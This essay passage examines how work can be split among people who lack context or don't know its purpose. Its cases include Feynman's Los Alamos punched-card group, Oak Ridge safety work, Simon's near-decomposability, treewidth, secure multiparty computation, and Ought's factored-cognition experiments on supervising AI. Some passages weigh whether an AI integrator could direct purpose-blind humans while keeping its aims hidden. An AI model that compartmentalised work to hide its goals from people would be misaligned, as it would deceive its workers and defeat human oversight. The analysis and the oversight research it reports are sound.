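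Most of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of recruits with technical ability. Feynman recalled that the Army had put them in barracks, set them to work on numbers they didn't understand and told them nothing. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman thought the soldiers should know what they were doing, and Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to give them a lecture.

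Feynman wrote that the lecture produced a "complete transformation". The operators were excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They also learned what the numbers meant, for example that a higher pressure meant the bomb would release more energy. They began to work at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used. They finished nine problems in three months.

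On these figures, the group's output rose ninefold. Other accounts suggest a smaller increase. Archer thinks Feynman gave the lecture in about April 1945, after a March in which the group finished nothing. He puts the earlier pace at less than one problem a month and counts twelve problems from April through July, or three a month. Lewis counts eight problems by the end of 1944, while Feynman remembered three. Eight problems in about nine months is nearly one a month, which fits Archer's account. If the pace rose from that to three a month, output slightly more than tripled.

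Output tripled, but the lecture was not the only change. In January 1945 the laboratory had removed Stanley Frankel, who designed the punched-card procedure and ran the group jointly with Eldred Nelson. Frankel had trouble getting along with the soldiers and had become fascinated by the machines. Feynman remembered him working out how to make one print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, while the group's real work slowed down. Frankel knew what the machines were for, so knowing the purpose of the work does not guarantee sensible priorities.

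Feynman, who got on well with the soldiers, took over supervision. In April and May he was also acting head of the group, because Nelson was in hospital with a broken leg. If Feynman gave the lecture in April, the operators learned what their work was for at about the same time as they got a more energetic boss with more authority.

The equipment had also improved. The original machines could multiply two numbers but could not divide, so operators had to look up the reciprocal in a separate deck of cards and multiply by that. From November 1944 the group had new machines that could multiply three numbers together, two of which could also divide. These must have saved work, but they had been running for months before the bad March, so they don't easily explain a sudden improvement in April. The timing also makes the lecture look somewhat more effective than it was. A group that finished nothing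 one month will probably do better the next, whatever anyone says to it, especially if some of its problems are already half finished.

The most important change was probably running several problems at once. A single deck of cards left most of the machines idle while it went around the room. The group started using a different colour of card for each problem, so two or three could go around together without getting mixed up. Lewis credits the operators with this idea, while the Department of Energy's *Computers* credits Feynman. If three problems were always running and the group finished three a month, each took about a month, not much less than in 1944. Sometimes fewer than three were running, so the operators probably did get somewhat faster at individual problems, but most of the gain could have come from the coloured cards. Lazarus and colleagues, in their short account of the improvement,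 mention only "later methods" and not the lecture.

Anyone working in the room could see that machines were idle, and could have thought of the coloured cards without knowing about the bomb. The operators' other well-known invention required more understanding. Shortly before the test of the plutonium bomb in July 1945, the physicist Robert Christy asked for a prediction, within about a month, of how the final design would perform. Feynman said it was impossible, because running several problems at once didn't make any one of them finish sooner. He then proposed setting all other problems aside, and the operators offered to work double shifts.

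Feynman's wife died while this was going on, and he was away for three days. He came back to find cards of three colours going around the room and reminded the operators that they were supposed to be running only one problem. They told him to get out and wait for an explanation.

The operators were in fact running one problem and repairing it as they went. The numbers on each card depended on those on nearby cards in the previous cycle, so a mistake spread only a few cards further each cycle and left the rest correct. Previously, the operators had redone all the work from the mistake onward. Now they let the full deck of about fifty cards continue while they reran a separate deck of about ten cards from around the mistake. The small deck went through faster, so it caught up with the full one and the operators could replace the bad cards. When they found a mistake in the small deck, they corrected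 it with an even smaller one.

To invent this, the operators had to understand how numbers on one card affected those on another. They could have learned that by watching mistakes spread, or from a lecturer who told them they were simulating an explosion in a mine. Knowing that higher pressure meant more energy might have helped them notice an absurd result, but that relationship holds for explosions in general. Nor did they need to know about the bomb to decide which mistakes to correct. The physicists had designed the calculation to tolerate small errors, so the operators could follow a rule to correct only the more significant digits.

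Knowing the true purpose may have had its greatest effect on the operators' willingness to work double shifts and think about the procedure at night. Feynman's lecture covered both the work's purpose in the war and a good deal of technical explanation. No group heard only one of the two, so their effects are hard to separate. The human computers upstairs never heard a similar lecture, but they worked on many different kinds of problem, so their output is not a useful comparison.

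### Telling crowd workers about tumours

Experiments can isolate the effect of motivation better. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They were asked to click on the centre of each of the 90 cells in an image, which took about five minutes. They earned ten cents for the first image, nine cents for the second, and so on down to two cents, and could stop after any image.

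Chandler and Kapelner randomly assigned workers to three groups. They told the first group that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and thanked them for it. They told the second group only that they were marking "objects of interest". They didn't tell the third group the purpose either, but said that their work would be discarded.

Of the people who heard about the tumours, 80.6% finished at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those who heard only about objects of interest. The difference was larger for five or more images. In the first group 45.6% did that many, nearly a quarter more than the 37.1% in the second. The people whose work would be thrown away did about as many images as those who didn't know the purpose.

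Chandler and Kapelner measured quality by how often a click landed within two pixels of a cell's true centre. People who were told about the tumours did more work, but their accuracy was less than one percentage point higher, which could easily be chance. People who were told that nobody would keep the work did no less of it, but their accuracy was about seven points lower. Chandler and Kapelner note that people have little reason to aim well when they know no one will check their clicks.

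Knowing the purpose unsurprisingly did little for quality, because it gave workers almost no information they could use. Everyone watched the same demonstration of what to click on, and Chandler and Kapelner had deliberately chosen cells that were easy to recognise. A real pathology slide has ambiguous shapes, and someone who knows that a doctor is looking for cancer might decide to mark the doubtful ones. This task required no such decisions, so the experiment tested only how purpose affects motivation.

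The stated purpose was also false, or at least misleading. Chandler and Kapelner had made the ten images by pasting the same clusters of cells onto different backgrounds, and they already knew where every cell was, so cancer researchers had nothing to learn from the clicks. The workers who did extra images were responding to a cover story. Some workers in the uninformed group guessed part of that story. One of them assumed that the objects were cells and found this "kind of interesting". Guesses like this would make the measured effect smaller than if the uninformed workers had guessed nothing.

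The organisational psychologist Adam Grant found much larger effects in field experiments with people who phoned a university's alumni to ask for donations. In the best known, published in 2007, some callers spent a few minutes with a student whose scholarship the donations had paid for. A month later they were spending 142% more time on the phone than before and raising 171% more money. Callers who read a letter from the student but did not meet him showed no significant change. In later experiments, Grant found that fundraisers performed better, and lifeguards became more dedicated and helpful, when given stories about the good their work could do.

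All of Grant's callers knew that they were raising money for a university, so these experiments did not compare people who knew the purpose with people who did not. They are better evidence that being told the purpose may motivate people less than meeting someone who benefits. That would make it harder for an employer to motivate workers with a false purpose, because the employer would have to present a beneficiary, though an actor might be enough. Time on the phone and money raised also measure persistence more than judgment. Trying harder usually helps a fundraiser raise more money, but it is less likely to help an engineer who has the wrong specification.

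### Neutrons at Oak Ridge

According to Feynman, staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plants were practising how to purify uranium while an experimental apparatus produced the first tiny amounts of uranium-235. Los Alamos sent them instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but despite their efforts they kept getting it wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army objected because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but it eventually let him visit.

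As Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they did, and he asked whether it might explode.

The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far more effective at splitting uranium-235. Feynman estimated that a chain reaction in water needed less than a tenth as much uranium as a bomb, and perhaps only a hundredth. Such a reaction could kill people nearby with radiation. Caring deeply about the war would not have alerted a worker to this danger as he wheeled the container along.

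Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant at Oak Ridge and note where uranium would accumulate. Two groups at Los Alamos, one of them Feynman's, calculated how much could safely be in one place. When Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room but not the boxes in the room next to it. Neutrons can pass through the wall between two rooms, so two people could each keep a safe number of boxes in their own room and still create a danger together.

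A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the plant's staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that the staff could not obey a set of rules unless they understood the reasons for them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The colonel agreed. Feynman then explained to the staff why slow neutrons were dangerous, why they had to keep the material apart, and how cadmium in a solution could absorb neutrons.

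Nobody tested whether the rules alone would have been enough. Adding cadmium and spacing out boxes are simple instructions, and workers in a finished plant with a fixed routine might have followed them well without an explanation. But with the explanation, the staff also set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plants.

When Feynman returned a few months later, the engineers showed him blueprints for a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve would let a dangerous amount of uranium collect. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol that he thought might be a window and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and discovered that he had found a flaw by accident. They had missed it even though they knew the physics. But Feynman could hardly have written rules to cover every pipe in a plant whose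 blueprints he could not read. Someone had to understand both the physics and the piping, and it was easier to teach the engineers the physics.

The staff did not need to know about the bomb for any of this. A chain reaction in a tank is just as dangerous if the uranium is for a power station, so an employer could have explained the hazard truthfully while lying about the product. The colonel still had reason to hesitate, because workers in a secret wartime Army plant might soon have suspected a weapon once they learned that the material they were purifying could suddenly release a lot of energy.

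## What makes a task hard to divide

How well a task divides depends largely on what passes between its parts. At Oak Ridge, neutrons could pass through the wall between neighbouring storerooms, so neither room could safely be left to a keeper who knew nothing about the other.

### Strong and weak links

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon also explained this by imagining a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at about the same temperature.

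Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*, because the links between its main parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run they affect it only in aggregate. To predict how one room will warm the next, you need only its average temperature, not the temperature of each cubicle. Work with this structure is easy to divide because people can do their own parts for a while without hearing from anyone else, and when they do need information, a short summary is enough.

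Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature, partly because complex things form faster out of stable smaller pieces. He acknowledged that people might also fail to notice or understand systems that lack this structure. The same could be true of projects, since a list of large undertakings that succeeded with divided labour will leave out those that nobody could work out how to divide.

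A weak link between parts can still be important. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, identifies non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes, as a problem for near-decomposability. A slightly warmer room makes the next room slightly warmer. But if two neighbouring storerooms hold uranium, a few extra boxes in one may make little difference until the total is close to what a chain reaction needs. A few more could then kill someone, so the keeper of the other storeroom could not safely rely on the link being weak.

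Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would test fifty billion billion on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred trials of single settings. Ten strangers could then take one dial each, without knowing about the other dials or what was in the safe. Without the clicks they could achieve nothing separately, because no dial gives any sign of being right until all ten are. Context-free work therefore goes much better when there is a test people can apply to their own part alone, like the gauges a machinist uses to check whether a bracket is good.

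### Where to draw the boundaries

How well a job divides depends on where it is cut. Von Hippel (1990), in *Task Partitioning*, gives the example of two firms designing an aircraft. One could design the body and the other the engine, or one could design the front half of both and the other the back half. The second plan would not work, because almost any change to the shape of the front would force a change at the back.

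Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, measures how interdependent two tasks are by the probability that doing one to specification will require related problem-solving in the other. In a car engine, this probability is close to one for designing the top of a piston and the cavity above it, because together they form the combustion chamber, and close to zero for designing a piston and the alternator.

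His other example is two decorators who each design half of the same room. This could work, absurd as it sounds, for a hotel chain with a strict formula, where one decorator could do the windows and the other the furniture. The room is the same as it would be without the formula, but the chain has already made the decisions that would have forced the decorators to consult each other.

Software engineers often try to divide programs so that this kind of consultation is unnecessary. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas proposed *information hiding*, which means drawing boundaries around the decisions most likely to change. His example is a program that makes an index of titles. It creates every version of a title that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then lists all the versions alphabetically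 so that a reader can look up the title under any of its words.

Parnas compared two ways of dividing the program into modules. The conventional way follows the steps of the job, with one module to read the titles, another to shift the words, and others to alphabetise and print. All of them work directly on the stored text, so they depend on how the computer stores it. In Parnas's alternative, only one module depends on this. The others use that module to get what they need, such as the third character of the second word in line five. If someone later changes how the computer packs characters into memory, every module in the conventional program has to change, but only one in the alternative does. The alternative also lets programmers start work separately much sooner, because they don't have to agree on detailed storage formats first.

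Both versions work, and Parnas did not measure how much time his would save. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so it hardly needed dividing. The principle also requires someone to foresee which decisions will change. Parnas got one boundary wrong because he required his module for the shifted titles to supply them in a particular order. This needlessly ruled out some reasonable designs, and he noticed only in hindsight. An integrator doing something for the first time will probably make more mistakes of this kind.

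Information hiding is for convenience rather than secrecy, and programmers on a normal project can usually read one another's modules. But once an integrator has divided a program this way, it takes little extra effort to forbid this. An employer with a secret could get well-designed compartments just by following good engineering practice, and the arrangement would not look suspicious.

Car manufacturers do something similar when they order a component as a "black box" and leave the detailed design to the supplier. Von Hippel cites an estimate by Kim Clark and colleagues that carmakers who did an extra 20% of the engineering themselves would take eight months longer to develop a new model. He suspects the benefit of leaving design to the supplier varies by component. An alternator has little effect on the design of other parts, but the ducts that carry air to passengers have to fit around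 many other parts, so the duct designer needs to keep talking to the people designing the rest of the car.

The sociologist James Thompson classified interdependence by how work flows between groups. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, summarise his three types:

- *Pooled*: each group contributes separately to the organisation, and no work passes between them, as with two branches of a shop.
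- *Sequential*: one group's output is the next group's input, as on an assembly line.
- *Reciprocal*: a group's output comes back to it through other groups, as when an architect and a structural engineer keep revising the same drawing.

Thompson thought that organisations could coordinate pooled work with standard rules and sequential work with a plan, but that reciprocal work required people to adjust to one another as they worked. Context-free workers can follow rules and plans, but they cannot adjust to work they never see. If an architect and an engineer were revising the same drawing, an integrator could carry it between them so that they never met, but the integrator would have to understand each revision well enough to know what to pass on.

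Thompson's types only rank interdependence. Earlier critics, quoted by Victor and Blackburn, asked whether three pooled links amount to more or less than one reciprocal link. Victor and Blackburn propose an index from 0 to 1 that measures how much one group's results depend on another's actions. A sales manager whose results depend entirely on whether the credit manager approves an order scores 1. The index is useful for comparing pairs of groups, but it does not show how many decisions in a project someone has to consider together.

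### Knowledge that is hard to hand over

Even when a task is divided in sensible places, people working on one piece may need information from another. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information *sticky* if it costs a lot to get it to a particular person in a form they can use. He cites the economist David Teece's study of 26 international technology transfers, which measured the cost of passing on know-how that was not already in the equipment, blueprints or specifications. This cost averaged 19% of the total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%.

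Information can be sticky because nobody knows beforehand which details matter. A scientist interviewed about copying a gravity-wave detector pointed out that the result might depend on how its builder glued on the sensors. If a technician always weighed them down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*, he might not think to mention it.

Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre found the same difficulty when they studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers' laboratory was two or three hours' drive from the factory. Diagnosis of a fault moved between the two places about twice on average, and in some cases seven times. No single fact was hard to send to the laboratory, but the engineers had to investigate at the factory to find out which facts they needed. If they had stayed in the laboratory and seen only what an integrator sent them, the integrator would have had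 to do much of the diagnosis first.

The most extreme case is *tacit* knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Von Hippel, in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, describes it as a subset of sticky information. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, observes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance, and can recognise an acquaintance they could not describe well enough for a stranger to identify. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

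Polanyi argued that we rely on such clues while paying attention to the whole, and that a clue loses its meaning when we concentrate on it alone. His example was the word "table", which no longer seems to mean anything after we repeat it twenty times while listening to its sound. If he was right, an employer could not get 550 people to recognise Gold by having each of them examine one feature. Fuchs needed to see the whole man, but he did not need to know why anyone was asking. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to context-free work but a much smaller one to purpose-blind work.

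Organisations can sometimes redesign a task so that less of the sticky information has to move. Von Hippel's best example is the custom computer chip. Customers used to tell a manufacturer what they wanted, and the manufacturer designed a chip and built an expensive prototype. The customer usually found faults, and they had to start again. Manufacturers later put their knowledge of what a factory can produce into design software. Customers could then design and simulate a circuit themselves, and the factory could make it without understanding what it was for.

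So the factory's work became much closer to purpose-blind, but only because the creative part moved to the customer, who knew the purpose. The software's maker also needed to understand well what customers in general might want. Von Hippel notes that firms often let outside suppliers develop components of an innovative product without special legal precautions, because "revealing a part does not reveal the whole".

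### Counting linked decisions

*Treewidth* is a mathematical measure of how many linked decisions someone must consider together. In a drawing of the problem, each dot represents a decision, and a line connects two dots whenever a rule involves both decisions. Overlapping groups of dots, called bags, cover the drawing and are joined into a tree, which is a network without loops. All the decisions in a rule must appear together in at least one bag. The bags that share a decision must form a connected part of the tree, so that the people working on them can pass along what they have settled about it. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, when the bags are chosen to make that largest bag as small as possible.

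Three tasks with twelve decisions each show how much this number can vary.

The first is to paint twelve beach huts in a row so that no two neighbours are the same colour. The huts form a chain, so eleven people can each take a pair of neighbouring huts. Every bag then has two decisions, and the treewidth is 1. The first person works out which colours for hut 2 would leave a permitted colour for hut 1 and passes that list to the second person, who uses it to list the possible colours for hut 3, and so on. The last person picks a colour for hut 12, and the choices then pass back along the row. Each person has to pass on every possibility, because someone further along might rule out the first one that seemed to work.

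The second task is to plant twelve plots, in four columns of three, so that no plot has the same crop as the one beside, above or below it. The first person takes the three plots in the first column and the top plot in the second. The next person drops the top plot in the first column and adds the middle plot in the second. Nine people can cover the whole field this way, with four plots each. Every arrangement has a bag of at least four plots, so the treewidth is 3. The messages are longer than in the first task because each person has to tell the next which combinations of crops are possible for the three plots they share.

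The third task is to choose the amounts of twelve spices in a blend, where the right amount of each depends on all the others. Because every decision is linked to every other, one bag has to contain all twelve, and the treewidth is 11.

| Task | Links | Treewidth | Decisions considered together | Combinations of those decisions, with ten options each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of huts | 11 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
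| Grid of plots | 17 | 3 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Blend of spices | 66 | 11 | 12 | 1 trillion |

A bigger task is not necessarily harder to divide. A row of a thousand huts still has a treewidth of 1, and a field three plots wide and a thousand long still has a treewidth of 3.

Treewidth can also make a task look harder to divide than it is. Suppose twelve departments share a fixed budget. Each department's spending affects what is left for all the others, so a drawing of the links looks like the one for the spices. But the departments can decide in turn, and each needs to know only the total spent so far. As in Simon's building, the parts have to share only an aggregate. An integrator can make a task much easier to divide by finding a summary like this, but there may not be one for the spices.

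*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses treewidth to divide problems for language models. The first test used logic puzzles written as stories. In the ordinary version, the model saw all of a puzzle's conditions while it worked out an answer step by step. In the divided version, a program found a condition that the current answer broke and showed the model only the conditions in that condition's bag. Dividing the puzzles raised the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 49.3% to 58.1%, and the share that Llama-3-70B solved from 21.5% to 36.5%. Puzzles with higher treewidth and more bags tended to be harder.

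Some of this improvement may have little to do with treewidth. Llama solved 34.8% with tree of thoughts, in which the model sees the whole puzzle but explores several partial answers and keeps the most promising. On a smaller sample, dividing by treewidth got 29.27% right and tree of thoughts 26.82%. These percentages match 12 and 11 correct answers out of 41, so the difference may be a single puzzle. Dividing by treewidth had a clearer advantage in the amount of text used, since tree of thoughts used about eleven times as much. A more generic way of dividing the puzzles did no better than leaving them whole, and used more than five times as much text.

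In the second test, models had to turn plain-English questions into database queries. Zhou and colleagues divided each database into small groups of linked tables and gave the model one group at a time. Accuracy was 56.09%, up from 50.68% with tree of thoughts.

Both tests show that a model can do better with less information, if someone chooses well what to leave out. But the models were not purpose-blind, because they were given the whole story or the whole question at every step. In the puzzles, a program with access to all the conditions also alerted the model to errors, much like the clicks of the safe. The tasks also had rules that could be written down completely. Zhou and colleagues point out that ordinary software can solve both kinds of task directly, and that many practical tasks are too ambiguous to express in this form.

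### How much two people must tell each other

*Communication complexity* is the study of how much people have to tell each other to answer a question when each has only part of the information. Suppose two librarians have the same catalogue of a million numbered books, and each has marked the ones their library owns. They want to know whether their lists are identical. In the worst case, they must exchange about a million bits (yes-or-no answers) to be certain.

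If the two librarians can accept a tiny risk of error, about twenty bits are enough. They use a shared table of random digits to select books from the catalogue. The first librarian counts how many of these her library owns and tells the second whether the number is odd or even, and he checks this against his own count. If their lists are identical, the answers always match. If the lists differ by even one book, the answers have a 50% chance of differing. They repeat this with a new selection each time. If the lists differ, the chance that twenty answers in a row match is less than one in a million.

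Now suppose the librarians want to know whether the two libraries have any book in common. Mathematicians have proved that there is no similar shortcut for this question. Even with random selections and some tolerance for error, the librarians may need to exchange an amount of information proportional to the length of their lists. A single difference between the lists changes the odd-or-even answer for half of all random selections, but a short summary of either list contains hardly any information about a single shared book.

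Two teams that each design half of a building can easily confirm that they have the same version of a plan. Finding out whether any pipe in one half runs through a beam in the other can be harder, because someone may have to compare the two halves in detail.

This may not matter much for a computer. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, so an AI acting as integrator could collect both halves and compare them almost instantly. It matters more when the integrator is a person who has to read everything, or when the information exists only in people's heads.

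### The case that any task divides

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing analysed calculation by imagining a clerk working with paper and a fixed table of rules. At each step the clerk looks at one symbol and checks a note of what state the calculation is in. He then looks up in the table what to write, where to look next and how to change the note. A different clerk could do each step, and none of them would need to know what the calculation was for. The women at Los Alamos who each did one operation on an index card worked in much this way.

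Any procedure that can be written as an algorithm can therefore be divided into elementary steps for purpose-blind, context-free workers, however closely its parts constrain one another. Even choosing the blend of spices can be divided this way with a formula for scoring blends, because clerks can calculate the score of every combination.

A clerk might still learn something from the symbols, as Doodson did when he guessed Normandy from the tidal numbers. *Secure multiparty computation*, a set of techniques from cryptography, can prevent this. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a disease without revealing their own numbers, which are 12, 30 and 5. Each hospital splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring hundreds:

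| | Clerk A | Clerk B | Clerk C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 45 | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| Second hospital | 17 | 62 | 51 | 30 |
| Third hospital | 90 | 33 | 82 | 5 |
| Clerk's total, ignoring hundreds | 52 | 76 | 19 | 47 |

Each clerk adds up one column and announces the total. The three totals add up to 47, which is correct, but no clerk can learn anything about any one hospital from their column. The clerks can also multiply, although they have to exchange more messages, and with addition and multiplication they can do any calculation a computer can. The method fails if too many clerks share what they know. The clerks usually know which calculation they are doing, but treating the program as another secret input can hide that too.

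No law of logic or mathematics stops purpose-blind workers from doing creative work. A language model writes a poem by doing a very long series of additions and multiplications, and clerks could do the same arithmetic without knowing it would produce a poem. But a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, needs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word. If each operation took ten seconds, a million clerks who never slept or waited for one another would need more than three weeks per word. Secure computation would take even longer.

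The clerks would also be pointless, because an AI that has an algorithm for a piece of thinking can run it on its own chips much faster than people could. It would need people for physical work, or for thinking that it has no adequate procedure for. Physical work often comes with a procedure, so the machinist's kind of blind division may be enough. But when the AI needs people for their judgment, the proof that every algorithm divides is little help, because the AI has no algorithm to divide.

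People also cannot use their judgment on information that secure computation has scrambled, because the method protects a secret by removing the meaning they would need to judge it. Clerk A can add 45, 17 and 90, but cannot tell from them that one hospital had surprisingly many cases.

Much creative work consists of searching for a procedure. Simon described problem-solving as finding a recipe for a given blueprint. An architect whose clients don't yet know what they want has to find the blueprint as well. An algorithm that tries every possible house is easy to write, but running it would be like trying every combination on a safe with no clicks to show when a dial is set correctly. A good architect can see that a rough sketch is promising, which saves almost all of that work. A draughtsman who sees only the staircase would need some sign that one staircase was better than another, and often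 there is none until someone considers the staircase together with the rest of the house and the people who will live there.

Von Hippel writes, "Obviously one cannot partition a task before one knows what it is," but he adds that a team can divide a new project as it goes. Engineers who want to build an unusually fast computer might first compare one very fast processor with many ordinary ones working together. Once they choose, they can see the next problems and divide those. They don't have to predict everything correctly, because a badly chosen boundary in one part of the project won't necessarily spoil the rest.

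An integrator who knew the purpose could make these choices alone, hand out the pieces, and divide the work differently when the results came back, while the people doing the pieces remained purpose-blind. An AI good enough at this would need people only for the pieces. A less capable AI would have to let someone else direct the search, and that person would need to understand at least the technical side of the whole project.

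## Experiments on splitting reasoning into context-free pieces

Research on factored cognition began as a way to supervise AI systems that reason better than people do. Someone who cannot solve a problem may also be unable to judge an AI's solution. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed building up to such systems from small steps that a person could follow.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 subquestions to assistants who are as capable as you. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer at once. If each of them can call on another 100 assistants, the group has more than 10,000 members and over 2,500 hours in total, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

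Christiano's plan was to train a model to imitate the group's answers, use copies of that model as the assistants in a new group, and repeat. He called this *iterated distillation and amplification*. It could produce a system much more capable than any person, while a person would still endorse every step in its reasoning. But the plan works only if small, mostly context-free contributions add up to good answers. If they don't, developers will have a strong incentive to build AI in ways that are harder to supervise.

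Ought, a research non-profit, set out to test this. It aimed to divide difficult questions among people "who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018), and by July 2018 it had built two prototypes. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, expected trouble with problems that people normally approach by learning concepts over a long period. For example, a student who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier ones. People working for 15 minutes each would have to write down whatever the student had absorbed.

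### One question as a tree

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives a simple example of a question that splits well: how many cells are there in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, one of the world's smallest frogs? One worker can estimate the volume of the frog and another the volume of a cell, and a third can divide the first number by the second. Workers could split the two volumes again, for instance with these rough figures:

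- How many cells are in the frog? *48 mm³ ÷ 0.000008 mm³ = 6 million*
  - What is the frog's volume? *Half of 8 × 4 × 3 mm = 48 mm³*
    - How long, wide and tall is its body? *8 × 4 × 3 mm*
    - How much of a box that size would the body fill? *About half*
  - What is the volume of one of its cells? *0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 mm = 0.000008 mm³*
    - How wide is one of its cells? *0.02 mm*

The person who measures the frog doesn't need to know anything about cells, but the wording of each subquestion matters. If someone asks only for the width of "a typical cell", the worker may look up a human cell. If human cells were half as wide as the frog's, the final answer would be eight times too high, and nobody in the tree could see a mistake in their own work.

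Whoever splits the question also has to know that dividing one volume by another will answer it. The research organization Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to choose how to split questions of this kind, and its choices matched people's only 15% of the time.

### Ninety seconds or ten minutes

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one question or subquestion at a time and usually had 90 seconds to work on it.

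Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided this way, so the groups finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic, which probably made the task harder. Ought decided it would be better to limit how many characters people could read and write. It was confident that the same participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more time and practice, and thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

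Between September and November 2018, about 100 programmers volunteered for another Ought experiment, in which they worked on puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a computer program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, using the code so far and a shared document of notes, then handed it over to someone who had not seen it before.

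The players in the relay spent about 47 hours on 40 problems and solved four. The relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but this result is a poor measure of how much less. The players averaged only 70 minutes per problem, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns, and some of the players could not have solved the problems alone.

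The longest relay lasted 41 turns, and a mistake in one line of code survived to the end because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

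The relay players could look at anything their predecessors had written, so their work was not strictly context-free, but they mostly lacked the time to read it. Ben Goldhaber, who organised the relay, later said he could not conclude much from it about factored cognition, because he could not tell whether the trouble came from the problems, the teams or the software. He felt he had learned more from watching the players about what kinds of software and strategy people need to solve problems in pieces.

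### Judging arguments about film reviews

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of judging answers. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku, and the trees of subtasks for producing answers had become extremely large.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read no more than 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read it, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, proposed different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies became a new problem for a different judge. These trees of problems also became unmanageable. One was still unfinished after two months, when 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method worked reliably.

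Ought (2020) therefore tried something simpler. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, in which quotations supported subclaims, which in turn supported the claim. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step, with at most about 600 characters of text, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

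The final analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges evaluated the arguments step by step, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it was right 69% of the time.

But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, to get the best result while accepting few false claims. Under another reasonable rule, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, only slightly better than chance. Arguments without subclaims, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, did about as well (65%) as those with them. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that further splitting helped.

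Some of the errors came from the experts' mistakes in building the arguments, but others are hard to blame on anyone. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was commenting on immature adults. Anyone who read the full review could work this out from various details, but these were so scattered that no 200-character quotation contained enough of them.

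In another case, a reviewer's paragraph about the small humiliations of a film's main character made the film sound good, although no sentence in it said so. These are ordinary examples of integrative work. A judge has to read the parts together because each part's meaning depends on the others, much as Polanyi thought that people recognise a face from features they could not list.

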